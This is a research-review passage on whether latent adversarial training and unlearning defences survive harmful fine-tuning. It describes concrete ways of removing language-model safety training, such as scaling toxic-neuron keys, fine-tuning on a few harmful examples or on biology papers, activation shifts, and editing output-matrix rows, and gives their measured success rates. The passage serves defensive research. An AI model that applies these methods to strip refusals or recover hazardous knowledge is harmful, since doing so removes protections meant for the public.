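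Multiplying the key vectors of seven of these neurons by 10 reversed DPO's effect on toxicity. DPO had reduced average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208, and the edit returned it to 0.458. Multiplying a key by 10 turns a response of kᵢ·h = 0.3 into 3 for the same input h. The edit changes how the layer reads its input, so a limit on shifts to that input would not rule it out.

A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the old weights survive but found that the bypass was much more spread out. Toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect across four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The rest came from small activation changes across all the MLP neurons, about half of which pushed toward toxicity.

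Freezing the weights that matter most for safety does not reliably protect it during fine-tuning. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, froze these weights in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions. With 100 examples, attacks succeeded 94% of the time with nothing frozen and 89% with about two-thirds of the weights frozen. With only ten examples, freezing that many weights cut the success rate from 53% to 23%. They suggested that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old mechanism, which fits what Lee, Lee and colleagues later found by freezing whole layers.

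### Representation noising

Later weights can only use information that reaches them. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, therefore tried to remove the information needed for harmful answers from the activations themselves. Li and colleagues present the wrapper finding as part of the background to this defence. Its training loss, slightly simplified, is

L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

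The first term keeps the model good at harmless text. The second is small when activations on harmful text look like random noise, and the third makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. α and β set the relative weights of the three terms.

An attacker can also retrain the earlier layers, and the text of the request still contains all its original information. Noise at a single layer might therefore be easy to undo, so the method applies the loss throughout the model. Rosati and colleagues tested whether applying it throughout matters by freezing parts of Llama-2-7b-chat while they trained the defence, then attacking the resulting model. The table gives average harmfulness scores from an automated classifier.

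| Frozen while training the defence | After 1,000 harmful examples | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Output matrix | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The early layers were essential, and the middle ones mattered against the larger attack. Freezing the last third (layers 20–31) did almost no harm, but freezing the last layer alone ruined the defence against 10,000 examples. This inconsistency may arise because the method is sensitive to its training settings. Training without the noise term also gave poor protection, with a score of 0.70 after 10,000 examples.

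In further tests, Rosati and colleagues found limits to the protection that deep removal gives a model. The defence worked against types of harm left out of its training if they came from the same dataset, but training on harmful questions from a different dataset could break it. Attacks with more data and larger steps could also succeed. The defence made almost no difference to the model's resistance to jailbreaks, so a model can become harder to fine-tune for harm without becoming more robust at run time.

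### Evidence from models trained with LAT

The studies of later layers described here show that fine-tuning can change how ordinary chat models read their activations, and the formula g′(f(x)) shows that activation robustness gives no guarantee when this happens. But none of these studies used a model trained with LAT, so they don't show how easily fine-tuning could change a LAT model's later layers enough to remove its refusals. LAT could make refusal depend on more of the network, so that an attacker has to change more of it. However, refusals in Abbas and colleagues' single-layer LAT model depended on fewer directions than those in the ordinary model, so a small change to later weights might be enough to cancel them. Freezing a LAT model up to its last defended layer and fine-tuning the rest would be a good test, but nobody seems to have published one.

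### Perturbing every layer

A natural response is to add shifts at every layer during training. A change to any block then counts as a shift at that block's output, by the proof for several layers, so no block between defended layers is unprotected. The attacks on the later half of a model would become sets of shifts at defended layers, and the model withstands these shifts if they are small enough and the other conditions hold.

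The output matrix would still come after the last shift. Suppose the final activation h on a harmful prompt has length 64, and someone adds 0.001h to the row of the matrix that scores the word "Sure". The row changes by a vector of length 0.064, but the score for "Sure" rises by 0.001 × 64², or about 4.1, which multiplies its odds against any other word by about 60. Once the answer starts with "Sure", the model is in much the same position as in a prefilling attack. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model withstood most prefilling attacks, but the altered matrix also affects every later word.

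Defending every layer also does not limit the size of the changes. When Lee and colleagues restricted their attack to fewer layers, the total size of the weight update fell to 55% of its size in the unrestricted attack, but the average change to each matrix still trainable rose to 157% of its unrestricted value.

Developers can't compensate by making ε large at every layer, because shifts at different layers add up. A model that has to work normally under the combined shift probably needs a smaller ε at each layer, so less drift from fine-tuning would be enough to exceed it.

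## Tests of the same models under activation attacks and fine-tuning

In principle, a model can withstand every activation shift within a bound and still fail after fine-tuning. Three groups have tested on a large scale whether real models behave this way, by attacking the same models through both their activations and their weights. Fine-tuning usually did far more damage than the activation attacks.

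### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues saved eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from each of their eight unlearning runs and added one publicly released model, which made 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model:

- shifting the token vectors before the first block;
- shifting the activations at layer 5;
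- pruning, which deletes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least;
- LoRA fine-tuning on WikiText;
- LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers;
- full fine-tuning on biology papers.

The activation attack added bounded shifts to the model's activations on a short instruction that came before every test question. The same shifts had to work for all the questions, because a separate shift for each one could force the model to pick the right letter whether or not it knew the answer.

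The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and the best version from each of five of the methods. ELM trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, and TAR trains a model to resist simulated fine-tuning.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
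| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The LAT model gained 7 points under the best prompt attack and 32 under the best tampering attack, which brought it within 6 points of the original model's unattacked score. Fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the knowledge. The TAR model resisted fine-tuning much better but could barely write fluent text, scoring 0.12 out of 1 on a test of long answers, compared with 0.78 for the original. The original model had no lost knowledge to recover but still gained up to 5 points under attack, so a gain of a few points may only mean that a model has become better at taking the test.

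The fine-tuning runs lasted from one to 50 gradient steps. A single step on 64 papers of non-hazardous biology raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step is very unlikely to teach a model that much, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

A single fine-tuning step can also change activations substantially. Common optimisers change every weight by about the same amount on the first step. Suppose each weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes by 0.00003, and the input has 4,096 entries of size 1. If the signs line up so that all the changes add together, each entry of the output moves by 0.00003 × 4,096, or about 0.12, and the output vector moves by 64 times that, or about 7.9. This is more than the ε of 6 in one of the LAT implementations described earlier. It is a worst case for one input, since a real step is computed from a whole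 batch of text, but a model has many such matrices, and their effects can add up.

### Which attacks resemble each other

Che and colleagues also looked for patterns by applying principal component analysis to a table of score gains, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They gave more weight to models that had unlearned well. The method finds the combination of columns that varies most from model to model, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first three combinations, or components, explained 89% of the variation in attack success. The first component seemed to separate fine-tuning on biology papers, both LoRA and full-model, from the other nine attacks.

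Part of that separation may come from the size of the gains. The analysis centred the columns but did not rescale them, so attacks with large gains count for more. If fine-tuning gains ranged over 40 points and all other gains over 10, the fine-tuning columns would have about 16 times the variance. The first component would then separate them from the other attacks even if every attack exploited the same weakness.

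Fine-tuning also differs from the other attacks in how its success rates correlate across models, a measure that ignores scale. The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that was weak against one was usually weak against the rest. Shifts to the token vectors and to layer 5 also correlated with the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers correlated less with them, and the LoRA and full versions correlated less with each other than the activation attacks did with the prompt attacks. However, the 65 models are not independent, since most are snapshots from eight training runs.

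The link between activation shifts and prompts fits the reasoning behind LAT. But pruning and WikiText training, which change the weights, also behaved like prompt attacks, especially gradient-free ones. So whether an attack changes activations or weights doesn't fully explain which attacks behave alike, and the direction of the change may matter more. Pruning and training on unrelated text disturb the model without targeting the missing knowledge, whereas training on biology follows a gradient that probably points toward it.

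The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that it had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 models. Pruning and WikiText training still predicted which models the secret attack would break, but the correlations were weaker than before, and activation attacks no longer stood out as predictors. The evidence that activation attacks can stand in for unforeseen prompts is therefore weaker for a new prompt attack than for well-known ones.

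### Refusal models under the same attacks

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine refusal models, each a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that another group had released. They included Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT model, the matching model with refusal training but no attacker, and an "uncensored" model trained to comply with everything. For harmful fine-tuning, Che and colleagues used 16 or 64 examples of compliance from Sheshadri and colleagues' data, none of which were in the attacks' test set.

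Every safety-trained model, including the LAT model, was vulnerable to tampering. Fine-tuning was more effective than the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models, all but the uncensored one, which had little refusal left to remove.

Three components explained 96% of the variation, but a high figure is to be expected because nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways. All 11 attacks contributed to the first component in the same direction, so the models differed mainly in overall vulnerability. The results showed no sign of the split between fine-tuning and other attacks that appeared with unlearning, though a real split could easily have gone unnoticed with so few models.

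### LAT compared with filtered training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of defences under activation attacks changed under fine-tuning, though on only one of its two tests. A change in ranking is better evidence that the two kinds of robustness are distinct than a drop in every defence's score, because a stronger attack of the same kind would also lower every score but would not change which defence came first.

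They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, to keep the models from learning it. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. For comparison, they trained a model on unfiltered data and added either circuit breaking or circuit breaking with LAT. The LAT attacker shifted activations at six layers, from layer 5 to layer 30.

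A model can get 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions. The first kept 868 multiple-choice questions, leaving out those that three other models could all answer from the options alone. The second had 1,076 questions and didn't show the model the options. Instead, they scored each answer separately and took the one with the highest probability as the model's choice.

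| Attack | Circuit breaking with LAT | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Activation shifts, multiple choice | Held up better | Held up worse |
| Activation shifts, options hidden | Held up worse | Held up better |
| Fine-tuning on the removed biology | Knowledge returned much sooner | Resisted up to 10,000 steps |
| Fine-tuning on WikiText | Quickly stopped working | No change |

The harmful fine-tuning used 305 million tokens of biology text, far more than in most earlier work. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering resisted more than ten times as much harmful fine-tuning as existing defences that developers add after training. Circuit breaking with LAT failed under WikiText training, which means that its model had kept the knowledge.

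On multiple-choice questions, LAT did better than filtering under activation attacks but worse under fine-tuning. The ranking could not reverse this way if the attacks differed only in strength. But the activation result may be due to the test format. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that activation shifts worked so well on filtered models, which shouldn't have had much knowledge to bring out, and they suspected that the attack had taught those models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. When the options were hidden, filtering did better than LAT under every attack, so the reversal disappeared.

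Adding circuit breaking, with or without LAT, to a filtered model clearly made it more resistant to activation shifts but had little or no effect on its resistance to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues said it "might offer slight improvements" against fine-tuning. However, a filtered model already resists fine-tuning well, which leaves less room to improve.

None of the defended models withstood fine-tuning when the attacker also put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Circuit breaking had stopped models from using such passages, but fine-tuning removed that protection too. This seems to be the same weakness as before, since circuit-broken and filtered models both still have the ability to read and use the passage in their weights.

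### Tuned attacks on refusal

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of which had been trained with LAT. It tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result, which reduced the chance that an attack failed only because its settings were poor.

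Eight of the nine attacks were types of fine-tuning, six malicious and two benign. The ninth kept the weights fixed and optimised extra vectors at the model's input. An automated judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied in specific and convincing detail.

To limit the loss of general ability, Hossain and colleagues also discarded any attack setting that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. Without this rule, the most harmful result for Qwen3-8B came from a run that cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model with that much damage would be of little use even if it complied with every request.

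Even with the limit, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under its worst attack. Across the models, the average score was 0.82 after full fine-tuning on harmful examples and 0.81 after the LoRA version. The most effective attack, which trained models to respond to a particular jailbreak, averaged 0.84. The input-vector attack caused only mild increases in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size group that includes the LAT model.

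LAT made little difference to refusals after malicious attacks. The LAT model and three other defended models refused roughly 9–13% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. The input-vector attack was also weak against undefended models of this size, so a low score for the LAT model under that attack would not be evidence that LAT had worked.

In a smaller trial, larger models were no safer after harmful LoRA fine-tuning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Neither larger model had a special defence, so the trial does not show how LAT would work at that size.

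In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) found a similarly small benefit from LAT over 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. At regular intervals they multiplied a safety score by a general ability score, and they combined the results over the whole run. The safety score was based on wrong answers to hazardous biology questions. The LAT model scored 0.321 and an undefended model scored 0.316. They used only 100 questions per test, so chance could easily explain the gap. The undefended model was also a later release, Llama 3.1, while the LAT model was trained from Llama 3.

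### T-Vaccine and the strength of the attack

The results for T-Vaccine, the defence that perturbs only selected layers, depend heavily on the choice of attack. Hossain and colleagues first repeated one of the original experiments, in which 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. With their version of T-Vaccine, 7% of answers were harmful, below the 14.97% that Liu and colleagues had reported.

They then applied T-Vaccine to newer models and tested them with the full set of tuned attacks. On the two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was at least 0.70. Even before any attack, T-Vaccine had cut MMLU-Pro scores from about 40% to about 8%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. When the prompt included worked examples, the model often copied one of them. Without examples, it refused too often and got most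 of the remaining questions wrong.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that T-Vaccine may not be meant to produce a useful model until a customer has fine-tuned it, because Liu and colleagues measured usefulness only after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues also used the original settings on models those settings weren't chosen for. Better settings might have done less damage, but that wouldn't explain why the model became harmful again so easily.

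In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of the Booster defence against a weakened LoRA attack, which used few steps and data that was only 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. With the same defence, the score was still at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack, so testing only the weak attack would have made the defence look successful.

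Activation attacks need the same scrutiny. A LAT model that survives a weak activation attack may not have activation robustness at all.

### How well the attacks match

If a short training run makes the model harmful, LAT has failed to protect it against fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning and activation attacks were not equally strong. That result is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on LAT against fine-tuning. But an experiment meant to show that activation robustness does not imply robustness to fine-tuning needs a model that no activation shift within ε can make harmful. If such a shift could have made the model harmful, its failure after fine-tuning is not evidence about whether one kind of robustness implies the other.

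None of the three large comparisons establishes this. Che and colleagues limited the L2 norm of their shifts but did not report the limit, and they attacked only one layer. O'Brien and colleagues did not limit the size of their shifts. They used ordinary gradient descent, without the step that shrinks a shift when it exceeds a limit. They attacked five layers, but only layer 30 was among the six used in latent adversarial training. Hossain and colleagues added new vectors at the input rather than shifting activations at hidden layers.

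Although O'Brien and colleagues' attack had no limit on the length of its shifts, it took small steps that became smaller as the search went on, so the shifts may have been shorter than those used in training. Without knowing their lengths, we can't tell whether this attack was easier or harder to resist than the one used in LAT.

In at least the first two studies, the attacks also had to use the same shift on many questions. A model could withstand every shared shift of length ε and still be vulnerable to a separate shift of that length on each prompt. LAT trains against these separate shifts, and the drift from fine-tuning can also differ from prompt to prompt.

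In Che and colleagues' activation attack, the shared instruction was about a dozen tokens long. With 4,096 entries per token, the attacker could adjust roughly 50,000 numbers. A rank-8 LoRA update to one square matrix of the same width has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, and LoRA usually changes many matrices. Fine-tuning could therefore change the model's behaviour in far more ways.

Other differences favoured the activation attack. It ran the model forward and backward 600 times, whereas fine-tuning took at most 50 steps. It also optimised its shifts on 64 multiple-choice questions from the same source as the test, while fine-tuning used biology papers in a quite different format. More computation or data closer to the test therefore cannot explain why fine-tuning did better.

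Fine-tuning had the advantage in Hossain and colleagues' study. They chose the best of 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack but used a single published setting for the input-vector attack, which took about seven to eight times as long to run. The search for good settings may therefore explain some of the gap between the two kinds of attack. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Che and colleagues searched less thoroughly and still found fine-tuning very effective.

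### A controlled test

A better experiment would start with two models that had the same safety training, except that one also had LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues have released such a pair for refusal. For unlearning, Che and colleagues' 64 models are available to download from LLM GAT's *Model Tampering Evals*, and eight of them were saved during RMU training with LAT. Researchers could also train their own pair, which would let them record the exact bound, layers and token positions.

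The first step is to check that the LAT model is robust to activation attacks. The attack should use the same layers, positions, norm and ε as the training did, with a separate shift for each prompt, but it should search for longer than the training attacker did and start from several random points. If it finds many harmful answers, the model isn't suitable for the test. Finding almost none is strong evidence of robustness, though not proof. The researchers can then raise the limit above ε until the model fails, which shows how much margin it has.

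Next, the researchers would fine-tune the model on harmful examples and save checkpoints often. On a separate set of harmful prompts, they would measure the size of the shift that the new weights add to the activations at each defended layer and divide it by ε. They should do this at every token position, including those in the answer.

They could then swap halves of the original and fine-tuned models. With the split at the last defended layer, each combination tests a different explanation:

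| Combination | What harmful answers would suggest |
|---|---|
| g(f′(x)), all shifts within ε | LAT missed a harmful shift, or didn't cover the positions that moved |
| g(f′(x)), some shifts beyond ε | Fine-tuning moved the activations out of the trained range |
| g′(f(x)) | Later layers now read the same activations differently |
| Only g′(f′(x)) | The failure needs both changes together |

Swapping halves shows how one fine-tuned model fails, but an attacker who can't use that route may find another. Lee, Lee and colleagues saw this when they froze the early layers and fine-tuning removed refusal through the later ones. The experiment should therefore include three more training runs. The first would change only f and undo any step that takes a shift beyond ε. The second would change only f with no limit on the shift, and the third would change only g. If the model stays safe in the first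 run and becomes harmful in the other two, then safety depends on both the bound and the fixed later layers, as the proof assumes.

In the first run, the researchers can limit the shifts only on prompts they measure. Shifts on other prompts might still exceed ε, so the researchers would have to test for harm separately on the measured prompts and on new ones.

Researchers can use the model without LAT to match the strength of the two attacks. Suppose they adjust an activation attack and a fine-tuning attack until each gets harmful answers to 80% of requests from that model, then run both unchanged on the LAT model. If the rates are 10% for activation shifts and 75% for fine-tuning, LAT has protected the model mainly against activation shifts. If both fall to 40%, some of the protection has carried over to fine-tuning. The activation attack has to stay within ε for this comparison to work.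 If no shift within ε reaches 80% on the model without LAT, the researchers would need a lower target for both attacks.

The same experiment would also be worth running with harmless data. Customers may stop training before the shifts exceed ε, so activation robustness is more likely to help against accidental damage. These experiments don't need unusual resources, since O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs and most of the runs proposed here could be much shorter.

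## Why activation training sometimes slows relearning

One model that resists activation attacks but fails after fine-tuning refutes the claim that activation robustness guarantees fine-tuning robustness. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that training against activation shifts tends to help. Models that resist activation shifts better might also keep more of their safety after the same amount of fine-tuning. Or a model trained with LAT might take more fine-tuning steps to reach the same harmful result. Researchers who stop the test early can mistake this delay for a lasting benefit, since the model may look safer after 20 steps but no different after 200.

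### Relearning from two examples

The main evidence that LAT helps comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who removed knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. They used two unlearning methods, RMU and gradient ascent (which trains the model to make forbidden text improbable), each with and without LAT. They then trained each model on the same two examples of the forbidden text for up to 20 steps and tested it after 5, 10 and 20.

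The table shows each method's best score from these tests, averaged over three runs, with standard errors. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity.

| Method | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% ± 1.5 | 42.2% ± 0.9 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% ± 3.8 | 40.0% ± 1.1 |
| RMU | 50.3% ± 5.8 | 35.0% ± 1.2 |
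| RMU with LAT | 43.0% ± 7.4 | 31.0% ± 2.0 |

Without LAT, relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 59.9% with LAT. Relearning closed less of the gap with LAT in all four comparisons, but none of them is convincing alone. For RMU on biology, the difference is 7.3 points, with a standard error of about 9.4.

### A conflicting result for RMU

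Che and colleagues, who attacked 65 unlearned models, also tested RMU with and without LAT. The attack raised the biology score from 26% to 57% without LAT and from 32% to 64% with it. The original model scored 70%, so the attack recovered about 70% of the lost score without LAT and 84% with it, the opposite of what Sheshadri and colleagues found.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Che and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their attack score is the best result from six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on up to 400 texts. A defence that only delays relearning should do worse against a stronger attack. They also chose one of eight checkpoints from each training run, using a score that rises with forgetting and falls with any loss of general ability. This rule can select a checkpoint that has forgotten less if it has kept more general ability. That may be why the chosen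 LAT model, which did slightly better than the plain RMU model on MMLU and on long answers, started with a higher biology score.

Chance could also explain the conflict, because Che and colleagues trained each method only once. The standard errors for RMU in the first experiment imply that single runs typically differ from their average by 10 to 13 points, so a 7-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence that the methods differ.

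The results agree better if we compare the number of points each model gained:

| Test | Without LAT | With LAT | Gap closed, without and with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 37.4 → 63.0 (+25.6) | 26.9 → 55.4 (+28.5) | 102%, 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 28.4 → 35.0 (+6.6) | 24.4 → 31.0 (+6.6) | 45%, 35% |
| RMU, biology (Che and colleagues) | 26 → 57 (+31) | 32 → 64 (+32) | 70%, 84% |

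In all three tests, the LAT model gained at least as many points as the other model. The share of the gap closed is the gain divided by the distance from the starting score to the original model's score. If two models gain the same number of points, the one that starts lower closes a smaller share. LAT models started lower in the first experiment and higher in the second, which accounts for most of the disagreement.

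The lower scores after relearning are still a benefit. With gradient ascent, LAT also slightly raised the model's score on AGIEval, a test of general ability, so the extra forgetting didn't cause more damage there. But these figures don't show that LAT made relearning slower per step.

### Three ways to get the same result

LAT might delay relearning for any of three reasons. The first few fine-tuning updates might shift activations by no more than ε. Training against activation shifts might also make the loss less sensitive to weight changes, so each step achieves less. Or the model might start further from the behaviour the attacker wants.

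A lower starting score, slower relearning and a delay before relearning are hard to tell apart. In a made-up example, an ordinary unlearned model starts at 36% and regains 2 points per step until it reaches 62%. A second model starts 10 points lower, a third relearns at half the speed, and a fourth doesn't change for the first five steps.

| Steps | Ordinary model | Lower start | Half speed | Five-step pause |
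|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 26% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 | 46% | 36% | 41% | 36% |
| 10 | 56% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 20 | 62% | 62% | 56% | 62% |
| 30 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

After ten steps, all three defended models have the same score. The lower start and the pause each add five steps to the attack, however long the ordinary model takes to relearn. Relearning at half speed doubles the length of the attack, so it adds more steps when the ordinary model takes longer to relearn. All three advantages disappear by step 30.

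### Early updates within the bound

The delay in relearning follows from the proof about upstream weights. If this explains the results, a larger ε should give a longer delay, and protection should fail once fine-tuning shifts the activations by more than ε.

The evidence for a pause is weak. A pause should have reduced the points LAT models gained in a short attack, but the tests above showed no reduction. Sheshadri and colleagues first tested after five steps, so they would have missed a shorter pause. But Che and colleagues saw large gains after a single step with most methods, so even a short pause is unlikely.

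The proof also requires downstream weights to stay fixed, which is a problem particularly for RMU. Sheshadri and colleagues shifted activations just before the layer that RMU redirects, so every later block is downstream. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025), RMU changed only layers 5 to 7, and the paper suggests that RMU is fragile because an attacker can retrain the whole model. Such an attack changes downstream weights from its first step.

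### A loss that is flatter in the weights

LAT could slow relearning by making the attacker's gradients smaller. Let q be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to an activation that a matrix computes from an input x. One step of gradient descent on that matrix, with step size η, lowers the loss by about η‖x‖²‖q‖². If LAT halves the length of q, each step lowers the loss by a quarter as much. With an optimiser that moves every weight by a similar amount, each step lowers it by about half as much. An attacker can offset some of this by taking larger steps.

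Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect such a link between activations and weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, studied a method that resembles adversarial training but shifts the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for a small weight change that raises the loss, then trains the model to do well in spite of it. For a layer that computes Wx, the two kinds of shift give

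W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ and (W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx

Changing either W or x changes the Wx that later layers receive, so learning to tolerate one kind of change may help with the other. In one experiment, SAM raised a classifier's accuracy under attacks on its inputs from 3.4% to 25.4%, while adversarial training on the inputs raised it to 57.5%.

This shows that training against weight changes can protect against input changes. Zhang and colleagues did not test the reverse, which LAT would need. Their theory also suggests that adversarial training can have a much stronger effect than SAM. They analyse a linear classifier with one feature that an attacker can't flip and many weak features that an attacker can, each with average size m. Adversarial training with bound ε multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by m/(m − ε), while SAM with the same bound multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε².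 If m is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the factor is 2 for adversarial training and 1.002 for SAM. They note that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to networks with several layers.

Adversarial training on inputs can make the loss more sensitive to weight changes. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) proved this for a linear classifier with weight vector w in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*. The worst input shift of length ε lowers the correct label's score by ε‖w‖. The length ‖w‖ has curvature 1/‖w‖ in every direction perpendicular to w, so the loss gains curvature in proportion to ε. They saw the same pattern in ResNet18, an image network, and a much weaker effect with random noise. However, they measured the developer's loss with the input attack in place, so we can't infer from their result how steep a fine-tuning attacker's loss would be.

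The developer's loss and the attacker's loss can have very different slopes at the same point. In gradient ascent with LAT, the developer minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a forbidden token, and the attacker minimises −log p. As the token's score rises, the developer's loss rises at a rate of p and the attacker's falls at a rate of 1 − p. When p is 0.001, these rates are 0.001 and 0.999, so the developer's loss is almost flat while the attacker's is close to its steepest. LAT can still shrink q by making the token's score less sensitive to the activation, but a low and flat training loss is not evidence that it has done so.

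Flattening the loss directly seems to slow relearning. Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO, an unlearning method that treats the text to be forgotten as an answer the model should avoid. The unlearned Zephyr-7B scored 26% on biology with or without SAM. The next table shows both scores after relearning.

| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
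| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |

The advantage shrank from 13 points to 8 as the attacker added examples, but grew to 22 points when the attacker reused the same 20 examples. A defence may therefore look much stronger against repeated training on a few examples than against new data. Sheshadri and colleagues used only two examples. Researchers could test whether LAT has a similar effect by comparing the attacker's gradients in matched models with and without it.

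### A lower starting point

The third explanation fits the point gains best. If LAT has trained a model to keep forbidden text improbable under attack, that text should be even less probable without the attack. Relearning would then start from a lower probability, so it could take longer to restore the knowledge even at the usual speed.

The test scores may not show all of this margin. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 100 and one that gives it 1 in 10,000 can both score 25% on a multiple-choice test. Two models with equal scores may therefore start at different distances from the attacker's goal, and this caveat also applies to the SAM results. Better controls would match the models on the probability they give to the forbidden text, or train the model without LAT for longer, until its starting probability is as low as the LAT model's.

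Relearning can be slower even without a lower starting score, though. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the forgotten facts, and the test covered the other 20%. With a version of RMU that removed the most common directions from its weight updates, the score on cybersecurity questions rose from 28.0% to 50.5%. With another version that also aimed the unlearning at directions in which activations normally vary little, the score started higher, at 31.7%, but reached only 43.3%.

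Xiao and colleagues explain this with a formula for how much of the unlearning an attacker reverses along each direction k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If cσₖ² is 0.5, relearning reverses 99% of the change in ten steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 5% in ten steps, but 92% in 500. They also argue that gradients from different examples partly cancel along the low-variance directions, so recovery there might never be complete. The practical results are mixed. Aiming plain RMU at those directions hardly helped, as relearning added 25.1 points instead of 26.0.

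LAT could conceivably benefit from the same effect. Its L2 bound allows perturbations even in directions where activations barely vary, so training against them might spread unlearning into directions that relearn slowly. But in Abbas and colleagues' study, LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, and nobody seems to have measured this for unlearning.

### Delay and protection

LAT has shown little benefit against longer and stronger attacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking performed similarly overall with and without LAT, although LAT helped against some prompt attacks. Both versions failed after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. LAT also made little difference in the fine-tuning tests by Hossain and colleagues and by Dahlgren and Muhamed. We would expect these results whether LAT causes a short delay or does nothing in these settings.

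A short delay barely hinders an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took roughly six seconds per step, so 20 extra steps would add two minutes. Even a defence that made a 50-step attack ten times as long would add only about 45 minutes.

Delay is more useful when someone other than the attacker limits the training, since an attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep going. A vendor can cap the number of steps in its fine-tuning service, and an ordinary customer stops when the model has learned the task. If the unwanted behaviour would return after 100 steps without LAT and after 150 with it, LAT would prevent its return for a customer who trains for 120 steps.

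Claims about resistance to fine-tuning therefore depend on how long the test runs. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result from outside testers was resistance to several hundred. A more informative test would count the steps each model takes to reach the same score and continue until both scores stop rising. Sheshadri and colleagues stopped after 20 steps on two examples, when the gradient-ascent model with LAT was still about 7 points below the original, so their experiment can't show how long that difference would have lasted.

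## Defences aimed at weight changes

LAT may slow fine-tuning a little, but only as a side effect, because its inner attacker never changes the weights. In other defences, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model until the simulated attack does less damage. Nobody can simulate every attack, so such a defence might only replace a limit on activation shifts with a limit on weight changes, which a real attacker can also exceed.

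### Tamper-resistant training

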